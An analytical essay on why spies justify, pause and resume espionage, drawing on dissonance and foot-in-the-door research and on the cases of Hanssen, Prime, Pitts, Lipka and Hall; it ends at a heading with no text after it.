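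The Intelligence Community Staff offers only a little evidence that spies justify themselves more as they continue. Its subjects were anxious when they first contacted a foreign service, although some were also thrilled. As the relationship developed, the spying became much more bearable, and it continued or even flourished. Growing self-justification could explain this change, but so could practice, a reassuring handler, or several months without being arrested.

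### The justifications in spies' own words

The fullest collection of spies' excuses is in *Why Spy?*, Ursula Wilder's article on the psychology of espionage. She first published it as a classified article in 2003 (Wilder, 2017, *Why Spy Now?*) and later updated the cases from public material.

One common excuse is that the spying did no real harm. Aldrich Ames told the *New York Times* in 1994 that he didn't believe he had affected the security of the United States or the safety of its people. Robert Hanssen thought that in the whole march of history a little espionage "doesn't amount to a hill of beans". Ames said in the same interview that he was amazed and scared when the KGB arrested the agents he had named. If he had known what the KGB would do, he said, he would either not have sold the names or have "passed them out one by one". Spacing them out would have made him safer but done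 very little for the agents.

Other spies claim to have served a worthy cause. Jonathan Pollard, who spied for Israel, has described himself as a loyal Israeli soldier. In a 1989 letter from jail, he insisted that he had not spied "against" the United States, because the operation had served long-term American interests in the Middle East. Hanssen claimed to have played a small part in bringing down the Soviet Union by launching what he called his own war. That claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that he was selling American secrets to the Soviet Union at the time.

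Spies also say that their employer wronged them first. Jeffrey Carney, the Air Force linguist who spied for East Germany, was furious at losing his certification as a language instructor. He said that each time he took information out, he felt he was slapping his supervisors in the face. The CIA fired Edward Lee Howard in 1983, after a polygraph test indicated drug use and petty theft, and he grew steadily angrier over the following months. Unlike a spy who claims to have done no harm, a spy with this kind of grievance can admit that he is hurting someone and still think it fair.

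The separate self is harder to find in quotations, since nobody Wilder quotes says outright that another person did the spying. She argues that passing secrets creates a second, hidden identity that the spy must keep apart from his public one. Some people find this exciting and others find it exhausting. Keeping the two apart could help a man think of himself as a good colleague or a devout father. Hanssen's family was devout, and from outside he looked like a responsible breadwinner. But every spy has to lead a double life to avoid arrest, even one who constantly feels guilty, so a double life is poor evidence that he has also divided his conscience.

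John Walker doesn't seem to have needed an excuse. After his arrest he called spying an exciting game that was also "quite profitable". He blamed his capture on running out of money to keep his former wife quiet, and joked that he should have killed her. Wilder uses him to illustrate psychopathy, which involves a limited capacity for guilt or remorse. This kind of diagnosis is somewhat circular, because part of the evidence for it is the crime it is supposed to explain. But if Walker felt little guilt, he had little need to justify himself, and he still spied for about 20 years, so self-justification can't be necessary for a long career.

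Justification should be more important for people who are capable of guilt. Wilder includes in this group the spies she calls immature, who often have well-developed moral codes but act on impulse and regret it afterwards. Her example is William Kampiles, a young former CIA watch officer who sold the Soviets a satellite manual in 1978. He later said it never occurred to him that he had done real damage, and that he had thought more good could come of it.

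### Accounts given after arrest

Nearly all of these statements come from people who had already been caught. The CIA's *Understanding Espionage*, a plan for interviewing spies apparently drawn up for Slammer, limited the subjects to people who had been tried and convicted. The planners preferred recent cases, partly because memories change with time. A prisoner's motives for talking also change.

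Pollard wrote his 1989 letter to build political support for his release. In May 1998 he told the Associated Press that nothing good had come of his actions, that "there can be no justification" for violating the trust placed in him, and that he had made a mistake. He was serving a life sentence both times and stood to gain from presenting himself as a wronged ally in 1989 and as a penitent in 1998. He may have been sincere each time, but neither statement is good evidence of what he was thinking when he started in 1984.

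Kampiles also gave more than one account. He told the FBI that his motives were money, glamour and excitement, which is different from hoping to do good.

The Slammer interviewers also disagree with David Charney about when spies feel remorse. Charney places it early in a spy's career, but according to the Intelligence Community Staff, spies felt it only after their arrest. Even then, their remorse was mostly about their own stress and the pain they had caused their families, and hardly at all about national security.

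This disagreement may be partly about words. The Slammer team found that some long-term spies grew tired and wanted out well before they were caught, which Charney might call remorse. But a spy who persuades himself that the documents were worthless may ease his guilt and still fear the defector who might name him. If the Slammer interviewers are right, most active spies had already dealt with their guilt and were left with fear.

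Slammer's larger number of interviews doesn't settle the matter, because both sets of prisoners were recalling their spying after the fact. MITRE's *Insider Threat Psycho-social Indicator Research* reports that in 2014 the research organisation began cutting the Slammer data from 2,006 variables to 679 usable ones, and used them to test beliefs about spies that had rested on single cases. This analysis improves on anecdote and can identify characteristics that captured spies share. It can't fully correct for hindsight, because it can't recover what a prisoner has forgotten about his first year of spying.

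Things that spies wrote at the time are better evidence, and Wilder quotes a few. In July 1985 the CIA officer Jim Nicholson wrote in his journal that he was extremely tired of American society, and listed its consumerism and hypocrisy among the reasons. He volunteered to spy for Russia nine years later, in 1994, so he can't have invented his contempt for the country to excuse betraying it. After his arrest he stressed his children's future instead.

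Hanssen's letters to his Russian handlers are weak evidence for the opposite view. He told them he had proven "inveterately loyal" and willing to take risks that could cause his death. This suggests that while betraying the FBI, he thought of himself as loyal to the people he was selling secrets to. But he wrote this while complaining that they weren't answering him, so he may have just been choosing words that would get a reply.

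Of Wilder's sources, Carney's memoir comes closest to describing someone coming to believe in spying after starting it. Carney admits that when he offered himself to the East Germans one April morning in 1983, he lacked the conviction he claimed. He had gone across after a night of drinking alone and thinking about suicide. The officers persuaded him to return to his post as a spy, telling him that he would be working for peace, and he writes that he soon needed little prodding to betray his colleagues. He published this 30 years later, and his handlers had been trying to persuade him from the first day, so it isn't clear how much the spying itself convinced him.

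### How one act could change a belief

Cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957, could produce a change like Carney's. It is the discomfort people feel when their conduct clashes with their beliefs. For a clerk who has just sold his first document, it would work roughly like this.

The clerk believes that he is loyal but knows that he has given away a secret document, and this conflict makes him uncomfortable. He can't take the document back, but he can change what he thinks about it, perhaps by deciding that it was unimportant or that his employer deserved to lose it. When the handler asks for a second document, the request conflicts less with what the clerk now believes, so he finds it easier to agree. Selling the second document creates some new discomfort, which he deals with in the same way.

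Good reasons for an act reduce the discomfort without any change of belief. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) suggests thinking of total dissonance as depending on D / (D + C), where D is everything that clashes with the act and C is everything that fits with it, such as a reward or a threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that D is 6 for our clerk. If he got a trivial payment and C is 2, the ratio is 6/8, or 0.75. If he got a fortune and C is 18, the ratio is 6/24, or 0.25. The well-paid clerk can tell himself that he did it for the money, so he has much less need to change his mind about the document.

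The theory therefore predicts that beliefs change most when the reward or threat was barely enough to make the person act. James Fondren, who got at most $1,500 for each of the papers he wrote for Tai Shen Kuo, should have felt more need to justify his spying to himself than Ames did. A blackmailed spy should feel less need, because he can blame the blackmailer. This may be one reason why, as Burkett says, coerced agents stay resentful and do as little as they can.

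Festinger and Carlsmith tested the prediction on 71 male students at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and emptying it, and another half hour turning 48 pegs, a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then pretended that his usual assistant couldn't come. He offered the student either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, a young woman secretly working for the researchers, that the tasks had been fun. A third group did the tasks but told no lie. Afterwards an interviewer who didn't know which group each student belonged to asked him to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5.

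| Group (20 students in each) | Average enjoyment |
|---|---|
| Told no lie | −0.45 |
| Paid $20 to lie | −0.05 |
| Paid $1 to lie | +1.35 |

The students who had lied for $1 rated the tasks highest, as the theory predicted. The difference from the $20 group was statistically significant, but not by a wide margin for groups of this size.

The researchers left 11 students out of these averages, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Some had become suspicious or refused the job. Two in the $1 group told the woman the truth, and a third asked for her phone number so that he could explain later. It is sensible to exclude people who didn't lie or didn't believe the story, but doing so may have made the $1 group look more persuaded than it was, because students uncomfortable enough to own up were probably among the least likely to persuade themselves that turning pegs was fun.

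A more serious limitation for the study of spies is that the experiment measured only the change in belief. The students never had a chance to tell a second, bigger lie, so the results can't show whether those who had changed their minds would have been more willing to tell it.

Justifying what he has done might lead a spy to continue when he would otherwise have stopped. In the earlier model, a second sale adds 5 to the clerk's expected loss and earns him 8, so he makes it. Suppose each sale also causes him guilt equivalent to a loss of 6. The loss and guilt from a second sale now total 11, so he stops after the first. If he then decides that the documents are harmless and his guilt falls to 2, the total is 7 and he sells again. A clerk whose guilt falls from 20 to 15 still wouldn't sell, and someone like Walker would have sold anyway. Self-justification should therefore matter most for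 people who were already close to continuing.

### What the large replication found

After the first studies, researchers mostly varied choice instead of reward. They asked students to write an essay against their own opinion and stressed to half of them that they were free to refuse. Those students were expected to change their opinions more than the others, who could blame the instructions for what they wrote. If the same applies to spies, volunteers should justify themselves more than recruits whom a service has coerced.

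In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated this kind of study with 4,898 students, recruited through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. The 1983 study they used as a model had 30 participants, ten in each group. Vaidis and colleagues also fixed their main analyses before collecting data.

In most of the laboratories, two groups of students wrote arguments for raising their own tuition fees, believing that a university committee would read them. Researchers told the first group that taking part was completely voluntary and had them sign a form saying so. They just told the second group to write. A third group was also free to refuse, but wrote about other topics that a committee might look into. Most of the students had already rated the increase at least a week earlier, on a scale from 1 (strongly against)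 to 9 (strongly in favour).

| Group | Opinion beforehand (1–9) | Average change | Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for higher fees, free to refuse | 1.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| Argued for higher fees, told to | 1.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about something else | 1.62 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

Telling students that they could refuse made no detectable difference, although those students did feel freer to do so. With so many participants, the researchers would very probably have noticed even a small effect.

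Arguing for higher fees moved the students' opinions about half a point more than writing about something else did, whether or not they felt free. This fits Festinger's original idea that inconsistency is enough to cause dissonance, but it could also be that people who spend five minutes thinking of arguments for something find some of them convincing.

The two groups that argued against their own opinion reported more discomfort, as the theory predicts. But among those who did so by choice, the students who felt most uncomfortable ended up less favourable to the increase, which is the opposite of what one would expect if discomfort drives the change of belief. The students reported their discomfort after giving their new opinion, though, and by then changing their minds might already have made some of them feel better.

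Critics pointed out that the students who had only received instructions still felt moderately free, with an average of 4.44 out of 9. Perhaps both groups experienced dissonance, and so both changed. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, replied that nine earlier studies counted as successes had reported an even greater sense of freedom in their low-choice groups. They agree that their result doesn't disprove the theory. They also list about a hundred earlier studies of this type. Most had fewer than 25 people in each group and none had registered its plans in advance, so it is hard to put much trust in the large effects many of them reported.

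The prediction that volunteers will justify themselves more than coerced recruits has therefore lost most of its experimental support. Vaidis and colleagues didn't vary the reward, so they didn't test the prediction about pay, but the studies supporting it are older and much smaller.

If the duller explanation is right and people persuade themselves by producing arguments, then photographing a document in silence might change a spy's beliefs very little, and telling a sympathetic handler why he is right to do it might change them much more. Spies who use dead drops would have fewer of those conversations, so the explanation could be tested on real cases if enough were available.

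### Small requests and sudden bribes

Handlers like Burkett's, who ask for a telephone directory before anything secret, rely on what psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser introduced the idea in 1966. Their best-known experiment, about a safe-driving sign, tested whether people would agree to a large request more readily after a small one.

Because the experimenters decide who gets the small request, any later difference between the groups should come from the request, not from people's characters. Nobody has been able to make that comparison for spies.

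According to Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, Freedman and Fraser counted people whether or not they had agreed to the small request, and didn't report how many had agreed. Counting everyone protects the comparison, because dropping those who refused would have meant comparing agreeable people with a mixture of agreeable and disagreeable ones. But it also means the result measures the effect of being asked, which may differ from the effect of saying yes.

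The foot-in-the-door effect also seems smaller and less reliable than its fame suggests. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports a 2003 attempt to repeat the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine, in which the technique worked only in Ukraine. Reviews that combine many studies tend to find small effects, and nobody has since found one as large as Freedman and Fraser's.

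Nils Köbis of VU Amsterdam and his colleagues found in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017) that people were less ready to commit a serious offence after a minor one, contrary to the idea that small steps lead to large ones. In the first of their four experiments, as described in Pacific Standard's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, 86 students played the heads of construction companies bidding in a five-round auction. Some could first invite a public official to a banquet, which gave them an advantage, and only later offer him a private holiday for a bigger one. Others could offer the holiday straight away.

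Across the four experiments, people were more likely to pay the severe bribe when they could do so immediately than when they had started with a minor one. The researchers kept the payoffs the same, and differences in how participants judged the bribes didn't explain the result. Köbis suggests in the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up* that people may be reluctant to act corruptly again and again, especially in quick succession, and would rather take the whole benefit at once.

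Some spies, like Ames, worked up to their worst betrayal, while others began with a serious one, as Kampiles did with a top secret manual. The students' reluctance to repeat what they had done resembles Ames's original plan to make a single sale.

However, these experiments examine how people come to commit a serious offence, not what they do afterwards, so a spy could start spying suddenly and still find the second delivery easier than the first. The students also made several decisions within a short game, while a spy often has weeks between deliveries to calm down, spend the money and think of excuses.

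A first offence might even make someone want to behave better. The Slammer interviewers found that some spies thought about changing sides and working for their own government, either because they had lost their access or because they wanted to prove themselves. Kampiles tried this after selling the manual. He told a former CIA colleague about his meetings with the Soviets and hinted that the agency might be interested, which led to a 40-year prison sentence. He had vaguely planned something like this before the sale, hoping to show that he would make a good double agent, so he was trying to get a job more than to make amends.

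### From a laboratory hour to years of spying

The students in these experiments did not risk prison, and they had no handler who would contact them again. Their lies and essays took minutes. Vaidis and colleagues measured opinions immediately afterwards, so they could not tell whether the change lasted even a week. On average, students who had argued for higher fees were still firmly against them.

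The best argument for taking such small effects seriously is that a spy may make dozens of deliveries. Suppose someone begins at 1.6 on the nine-point scale, strongly disapproving of what he does, and each delivery moves him up by half a point. After seven deliveries he has passed the midpoint of 5 and mildly approves. But if each delivery moves him only half as far as the one before, the steps of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on add up to 1, and he never gets beyond 2.6.

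The large replication measured only the first step, which is the same in both patterns. Self-justification would be a powerful reason for long spying careers under the first pattern but a minor one under the second. The effect could be even smaller if spies' opinions drift back between deliveries.

Captured spies' comfort with what they did is some evidence for the first pattern, but many of them seem to have been fairly comfortable from the start. Nicholson's journal is a reason not to assume that spying produces the attitudes that excuse it. It seems most likely that self-justification removes an obstacle for spies who have some conscience, and that they continue mainly for other reasons. The first act probably does change the beliefs of some of them, such as Carney, but the experiments give little reason to think the effect is large.

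A better test would follow the reasons one spy gave over time, using only what he wrote while still spying. Hanssen's letters to Moscow, which run from 1985 to 2000, are probably among the best material available, although he was writing to the people who paid him.

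## Spies who tried to stop

Robert Hanssen stopped spying twice while he was still an FBI agent with plenty of secrets to sell, and both times he went back after years away. His handlers never knew his name, so they could not have come looking for him. This makes his case unusually useful for working out why spies return.

Two official inquiries questioned Hanssen about it. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) drew on more than 200 interviews, including long ones with him. The Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs' *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002) drew on about 400, and the commission's members or staff spoke with him four times. Both inquiries had to rely heavily on what he chose to tell them about his motives. The letters that Pluta quotes are better evidence,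 because Hanssen and his handlers wrote them at the time, but they begin only in 1985.

| Period | Passed secrets to | FBI post |
|---|---|---|
| November 1979 to spring 1981 | GRU | New York, then headquarters |
| Spring 1981 to October 1985 | Nobody | Headquarters (budget, then Soviet analysis) |
| October 1985 to December 1991 | KGB | New York, then headquarters |
| December 1991 to July 1999 | Nobody, though he tried in July 1993 | Headquarters, then liaison at the State Department |
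| July 1999 to February 2001 | SVR, the KGB's successor | State Department, then headquarters |

He spied for about nine of these 21 years, but a list that gave only his first and last dates would make his spying look continuous.

### Hanssen's first break

Hanssen volunteered to spy for the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, in November 1979, eight months after he moved to a counterintelligence squad in New York. While on duty, he took a package to a GRU officer at a Soviet trade organisation. He let the GRU know that he worked for the FBI but didn't give his name, and it paid him at least $21,000 over the next year and a half. He also betrayed Top Hat, a senior GRU officer who was working for the Americans, because he feared that Top Hat might be a threat to him, and Ames reasoned the same way five years later.

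He told the commission that he had been struggling to support a growing family in New York on an FBI salary, and had wanted to "get a little money" and get out. The Inspector General accepted that money played a part, but also cited his low self-esteem, his lifelong fascination with spying and the fact that he was sure he could get away with it.

In the spring of 1981, Hanssen's wife, Bonnie, found him in the basement with a message from the GRU. He played down what he had done. By his own account, he confessed within days to a priest of Opus Dei, a conservative Catholic organisation. The priest gave him absolution, told him he did not have to turn himself in, and suggested that he give the money to charity. Hanssen said he then broke off contact with the GRU and made several donations of $1,000.

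The commission instead links the break to Hanssen's transfer to Washington, and adds that he told an attorney as well as his wife and priest. Pluta dates the transfer to January 1981. If Bonnie found him in the spring, he was still reading the GRU's messages after the move, so her discovery seems the likelier trigger. But both versions rely on Hanssen's memory of events 20 years earlier.

The transfer gave him access to more secrets. His first job at headquarters was in the Budget Unit, which justified the Intelligence Division's spending to Congress and so had to know what every part of the division was doing. In 1983 he moved to the Soviet Analytical Unit, where he could learn about the FBI's most sensitive Soviet sources. He passed on none of this for four and a half years.

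If Hanssen had died in September 1985, his break from spying would have been a voluntary stop by any reasonable definition. The authorities would not have known about it, because they learned of his work for the GRU only when he told them after his arrest.

### The return in 1985

In October 1985, nine days after starting a new job as a supervisor in New York, Hanssen wrote to the KGB. He hid from the KGB that he had previously worked for the GRU. He later said he chose the KGB over the GRU because it was more professional, took a longer view and paid better.

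Pressure from a handler can't explain this, because the GRU did not know who he was and the KGB had never heard of him. Friendship can't explain it either, since he had no relationship with anyone at the service he wrote to.

Fear of exposure doesn't explain his spying much better. The FBI was making little effort in those years to find Soviet spies in its own ranks, so silence would have been the safest course. His first letter named three KGB officers whom the FBI had recruited, and he said openly that he did so for his own security. Those officers were in a position to hear about a new KGB source in the FBI, but he didn't become one until he wrote the letter. As with Ames, fear explains whom he betrayed better than why he was spying.

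Fear may explain the pause better than the return, because a frightened spy who hears nothing for years has reason to become less frightened. Suppose that in 1981 a spy thinks his employer is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful employer would have a 50% chance of catching someone like him within five years, and a careless one would have a 5% chance. His risk of being caught over those five years is therefore 27.5%. If he isn't caught in that time, the probability that his employer is careless rises to about 66%, and his estimated risk over the next five years falls to about 20%. After ten years without being caught, it is about 15%. A spy who stopped because he was scared could therefore start again even if his character and debts hadn't changed.

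The Inspector General gave a partly similar explanation for Hanssen's return to spying, writing that Hanssen knew he had evaded detection before. By 1985 he also had information, much of it from the Soviet Analytical Unit, that was worth a great deal of money. The Inspector General's other reasons are largely the same as those given for why Hanssen started, such as his craving for recognition and an obsession with espionage that he called an addiction. The Inspector General added that having spied before made it easier for him to do so again.

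That last point, a claim of state dependence, is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The same inquiry judged that the personality and background Hanssen brought into the FBI probably did more to start him spying than anything that happened to him there. With that personality and those secrets, he might have written to the KGB in 1985 even if he had never approached the GRU.

### Working for people who didn't know his name

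Hanssen kept his name from the KGB throughout the next period, which let him set the terms. In September 1987 he refused to meet its officers in America or abroad, and told them to accept his original conditions or drop him. Within days they left $10,000 at his usual site. The following year he wrote that he was much safer if they knew little about him. In 2000 he explained that his anonymity had been his best protection against betrayal by "someone like me".

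He also paused within this period. He missed an exchange in March 1986, and wrote at the end of June that he had been checking for signs of danger. After collecting $10,000 that August, he seems to have sent nothing for about a year. The next contact Pluta describes was in September 1987, just after Hanssen had moved back to Virginia. All his exchanges took place around Washington, so a posting in New York was probably enough to slow him down.

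The KGB put up with these gaps. In May 1990 Hanssen told it that he had been promoted and would be travelling for a year. The KGB congratulated him, told him to take his time, and promised that someone would keep checking the signal site however long he stayed away. It behaved much like the service in the earlier game, which kept quiet in case the spy came back. But it may have had little choice, because it could have exposed Hanssen only by letting the FBI see the documents he had supplied and work out who had stolen them.

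### The second break

On 16 December 1991 Hanssen collected $12,000 from the KGB and then broke off contact again. He told the Inspector General that he had felt increasingly guilty and had confessed his spying to Catholic priests. The Inspector General was sceptical of this account. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and Hanssen knew that the FBI and CIA had just begun a new hunt for a spy. The collapse and the hunt both made him more likely to be discovered.

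His last delivery is another reason to doubt that guilt was the main cause. On the disk he left that day, he proposed setting up an office beyond the reach of electronic surveillance, where he would exchange messages with the KGB directly by computer. He probably would not have proposed this if his conscience was about to make him quit. He could have changed his mind over the following weeks, but the convenient timing makes remorse a less believable explanation.

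The Soviet collapse mostly raised the chance that a defector or an archive would reveal what he had already done, which stopping could not change. The hunt for a spy also made each new delivery riskier. In the earlier model of the clerk, only this added risk to new deliveries gives a spy a reason to stop, so the hunt is the better explanation.

Loss of access may have contributed. He also told the KGB on the disk that a promotion had temporarily taken him away from Soviet matters. But he could easily get around this. In 1992 he broke into colleagues' computers and read sensitive documents on Soviet counterintelligence, then grew nervous and reported it himself as a flaw in the FBI's security. Nobody questioned his story. The next year, according to the commission, he walked over to his old section and took summaries of double-agent cases from its computer system.

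### The garage and the six years after it

In July 1993 Hanssen approached a GRU officer in the garage of the man's block of flats, said he was an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB as Ramon Garcia, and tried to hand him a package containing those summaries. The officer refused it and reported the approach. Russia protested to the American government, apparently thinking that the FBI had staged it. The FBI opened an investigation, which Hanssen followed on the bureau's computers.

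So the break of 1991 lasted 19 months, and it went on for another six years only because a Russian officer turned him down.

No handler had asked Hanssen to come. He had a standing invitation from the KGB, but he took a much greater risk by approaching a stranger from another service, the GRU. He later explained that he pitied the GRU and wanted to know why it was still running agents he had already exposed as double agents. The Inspector General noted that Hanssen's father, who had emotionally abused him all his life, had died the day before the approach, and that Hanssen asked his mother for $10,000 on the day itself. Hanssen denied that money was a motive and claimed not to remember that the death and the approach had come so close together.

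Hanssen seems to have been acting more out of crisis than habit. Most theories of why people begin spying, including Charney's, give personal crisis a large role, and it would be odd if crises mattered only the first time. Hanssen said that the failure "shocked" him out of his state of mind.

The refusal also comes close to an accident that would help separate state dependence from disposition, in which one volunteer's letter reaches an embassy and another's gets lost. Hanssen's 1993 approach had the same effect as a lost letter, but he came back six years later. This is some evidence that his wish to spy could last without a recent success. But he had already spied for nearly eight years by 1993, so the refusal can't show what he would have been like if he had never started.

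### The return in 1999

From 1995 Hanssen had an undemanding job at the State Department, where nobody supervised him and his computer was connected to the FBI's case files. He regularly searched the files for his own name and address. In the spring of 1999 he came across the FBI's search for a spy working for Russia. Hanssen was the spy, but the investigators suspected a CIA officer.

Hanssen said he decided to warn the Russians to "save" the suspect, and that the case offered him the excitement he craved. Fear does not easily explain the warning. While the FBI was pursuing the wrong man at the wrong agency, Hanssen was safer than he had been for years, and his best course was to do nothing.

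Money is a more convincing reason this time. His mother had given him more than $94,000 in the mid-1990s but told him in 1997 that she was running out. He had credit card debts, car loans and school fees to pay, and his finances were the worst they had ever been. He aimed to get about $100,000 from the Russians, which he thought would last him until he could retire from the FBI and take a job in the private sector. The earlier payments may have contributed to his money troubles, since he had used KGB money for school fees and an addition to the house, and people find it hard to cut back. But eight years had passed since the last payment, and raising six children could have put him in debt even if he had never spied.

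The Inspector General places his return in July 1999 and a $50,000 payment in August, while the commission places the renewed contact in October. A later SVR letter mentions an exchange in August 1999, which supports the earlier dates.

From then on, Hanssen sought contact more than the SVR did. The SVR welcomed him back, but over the next year it failed to collect several of his packages, and he turned to the mail. "Please, at least say goodbye," he wrote in March 2000. That summer the SVR proposed exchanges for November and the following April, a slow schedule for a man with urgent debts. In November he told his handlers that breaks in communication were "most difficult and stressful" for him.

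Robert Hanssen was planning another break from spying when the FBI caught him on 18 February 2001, two months before he had to retire. That day he left a package with an encrypted letter saying that his usefulness had ended and it was time to withdraw from active service. He had come to believe that someone had put a tracking device in his car. Even then he did not quit completely, and told the Russians he would be in touch the next year at the same time and place.

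### What could have brought him back

Hanssen's anonymity almost completely rules out threats, one of the four usual causes. Attachment to his handlers could have played a part, but only in 1999, because in 1985 he went to strangers and in 1993 to the wrong service. Money was clearly important in 1999 and probably contributed in 1985. Self-justification may have made it easier to live with what he did, and absolution in 1981 may have helped him treat the matter as closed, but neither is a reason to start again.

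He seems to have wanted the same things from spying after each break, so a stable disposition explains his returns better than the idea that he was trapped. He came back when he had something valuable to offer, wanted money or excitement, and thought he could avoid being caught.

The FBI also changed little. In 25 years it never gave him a polygraph test or asked him to disclose his finances, and it reinvestigated his background only once. The Inspector General concluded that the bureau had essentially no deterrent to espionage throughout this period. Someone who keeps having the opportunity to spy may keep taking it, even if spying the first time did not change him. State dependence and disposition both explain persistence through the spy, but an employer can also make a crime persistent by leaving the opportunity in place.

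Hanssen's secrecy did not keep him from being caught. The FBI obtained material from Russian intelligence files and a plastic bag he had used to wrap a package, which had two of his fingerprints on it. It also had a recording of a 1986 telephone call, and colleagues recognised his voice. At least some of this evidence would have existed even if he had not returned to spying after 1991.

### Geoffrey Prime leaves GCHQ

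Geoffrey Prime stopped spying by quitting his job as a Russian linguist at Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the British agency that intercepts foreign communications. He had offered to spy for the Soviets in January 1968, while serving with the Royal Air Force in West Berlin, by handing a note to a Soviet officer at a checkpoint. He joined GCHQ that September, after training in East Berlin.

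In 1973 Prime told his first wife that he was a spy. Hansard (1983), the record of the British Parliament, reports that she told a close friend, Miss Barsby, and that neither woman went to the authorities. Prime named Miss Barsby as a referee for his security clearance, and she assured the investigator that he could be trusted with secret work. He kept spying. Ames also kept spying after his wife found out. Bonnie Hanssen's discovery may therefore have led her husband to stop in 1981 partly because of what he believed about sin, or because he was ready to stop anyway.

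Prime left GCHQ when he was most useful to the Soviets. He became a section head in November 1976, with access to some of the agency's most secret material, and resigned the next September, telling his second wife that he was tired of the pressure. He had also been thinking of defecting. The Soviets had offered him a pension and the rank of colonel if he did, and he twice booked flights to Helsinki. According to The Washington Post's *Prime Guilty; Secrets He Gave Soviets Said to Cause 'Grave Damage'* (1982), he decided not to go because of his wife and her three young sons. Copps writes in *Quiet 'Loner' Who Enjoyed Football and His Family* that he doted on the boys.

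Prime, however, still had material to deliver after he gave up his access. A newspaper chronology, *The Treason of Geoffrey Prime*, reports that he left GCHQ with 500 photographs of top-secret documents. He might have meant them as a gift for the Soviets in case he changed his mind about defecting again.

The Soviets left him alone for two and a half years. Then, in April 1980, they got in touch and directed him to a cruise ship on the Danube, where he handed over 15 rolls of film. The following year, according to the prosecution, he went to Potsdam in East Germany, where they questioned him closely. They urged him to apply for another government job. He never did, and he didn't use the new equipment they had given him.

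The date of the last meeting is uncertain. Margaret Thatcher's first statement, in Hansard (1982), seems to put it in November 1980, but the prosecution said October 1981, and in May 1983 Thatcher said he had passed information until November 1981. Her later statement followed a full inquiry by the government's Security Commission, so 1981 is probably right.

Almost everything known about these meetings comes from Prime's 30-page confession, and because he faced a long sentence, he had reason to stress what he had refused to do. But the refusal is consistent with the other facts. He stayed out of government work and was no longer in contact with the Soviets when police questioned him in April 1982 about sexual attacks on girls. He told his wife about both the attacks and the spying, and she told the police. A court sentenced him to 35 years for espionage and three for the attacks.

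Prime's handlers therefore regained only part of his cooperation. They got the film he had already taken but could not get him to steal more, and they do not seem to have punished him for declining. It is unclear why he went to Vienna in 1980. He may have wanted money or approval, or been afraid to ignore the summons. Neither Thatcher in her statements nor the prosecution in its case mentioned a threat.

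### Earl Pitts and the men who weren't Russian

Earl Pitts, an FBI agent whom Charney interviewed, spied for the KGB and then the SVR from 1987 to 1992. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant* says he received more than $224,000, including over $100,000 that the Russians were keeping for him in a "reserve" account. He was dormant from October 1992. In August 1995 the FBI began a false-flag operation, posing as the SVR, and Pitts set about spying again.

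The FBI described Pitts as "dormant", which assumes that he had only paused his spying. If nobody had approached him, he might have gone back to the Russians in 1996 or never spoken to them again.

When investigators prompt a dormant spy to resume spying, his return is good evidence that he will spy if someone he believes is his old handler asks him to. That may be enough for a prosecutor. It is much weaker evidence of how often dormant spies return without such prompting, because that also depends on how often real handlers contact them.

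To see how large the difference could be, suppose that 60% of dormant spies would say yes to such an approach, that none would resume without one, and that the real service has a 5% chance of approaching each of them in any year. Over ten years it would reach about 40% of them, and about 24% of all dormant spies would go back to spying. If the FBI ran a false-flag operation against the whole group, 60% would agree. Investigators would find most of the group still willing to spy, though about three quarters would not have resumed during those ten years without the operation.

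Robert Lipka, a former NSA clerk, had been out of espionage for about two decades when an FBI agent posing as a Russian officer contacted him in 1993. There is no sign that he had tried to find a buyer for the papers he still had, yet he offered them to the man he thought was Russian. If the FBI had reached him in 1975 instead, he would probably be remembered as a dormant spy caught just in time.

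The approach may also put pressure on a spy. After years of quiet, he learns that his old service still knows where he is. He can't be sure that it is safe to refuse, particularly if he has confessed to nobody and the service has a file on him. Some spies may agree out of fear rather than enthusiasm. Pitts also believed that the Russians had more than $100,000 of his money, which gave him a good reason to stay on friendly terms with anyone who claimed to represent them.

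False-flag operations can't separate state dependence from disposition either. To find out whether earlier spying makes people more willing to spy, the FBI would have to make the same offer to similar employees who had never spied and compare their responses with those of past spies. It normally makes such offers only to people it already suspects, so it never learns how many employees it doesn't suspect would have accepted.

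### Those who stayed away

The best evidence that spies can stop comes from men who went on to other work. Lipka became a schoolteacher. Theodore Hall, the young physicist who described to the Soviets the implosion method for setting off an atomic bomb, moved into biology. He ended his career at Cambridge University, where he had pioneered the use of X-rays to analyse biological material.

Hall's motive may have made it easier for him to stop. He recalled in 1997 that he had worried in 1944 about what might happen if America alone had the bomb and then fell into a postwar depression. A spy can achieve a purpose like this. Once the Soviets had the design, and certainly once they had their own bomb, the argument for helping them was much weaker. Someone who spies for money or excitement, by contrast, will keep wanting more. Ideological spies don't always stop, however. Kendall Myers and his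 wife worked for Cuba for three decades, but they were supporting a government that always needed more help, rather than trying to prevent a particular danger as Hall was.

Hall's move to biology also mattered, because a biology researcher has few secrets that a foreign service would risk an officer to obtain. It is less clear exactly when his contact with the Soviets ended, or whether he chose to end it, so he is a better example of a spy who stopped without being arrested than of one who stopped voluntarily.

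Lipka's claim to have been a double agent may have helped him stop spying, since even a false claim made him look like more trouble than he was worth. Deniss Metsavas, the Estonian officer, told his handler in 2013 that he wanted to stop, but gave the GRU no such reason to lose interest. He still had a promising army career, and the GRU had recruited his father.

### Seven breaks compared

The breaks and attempted breaks line up as follows.

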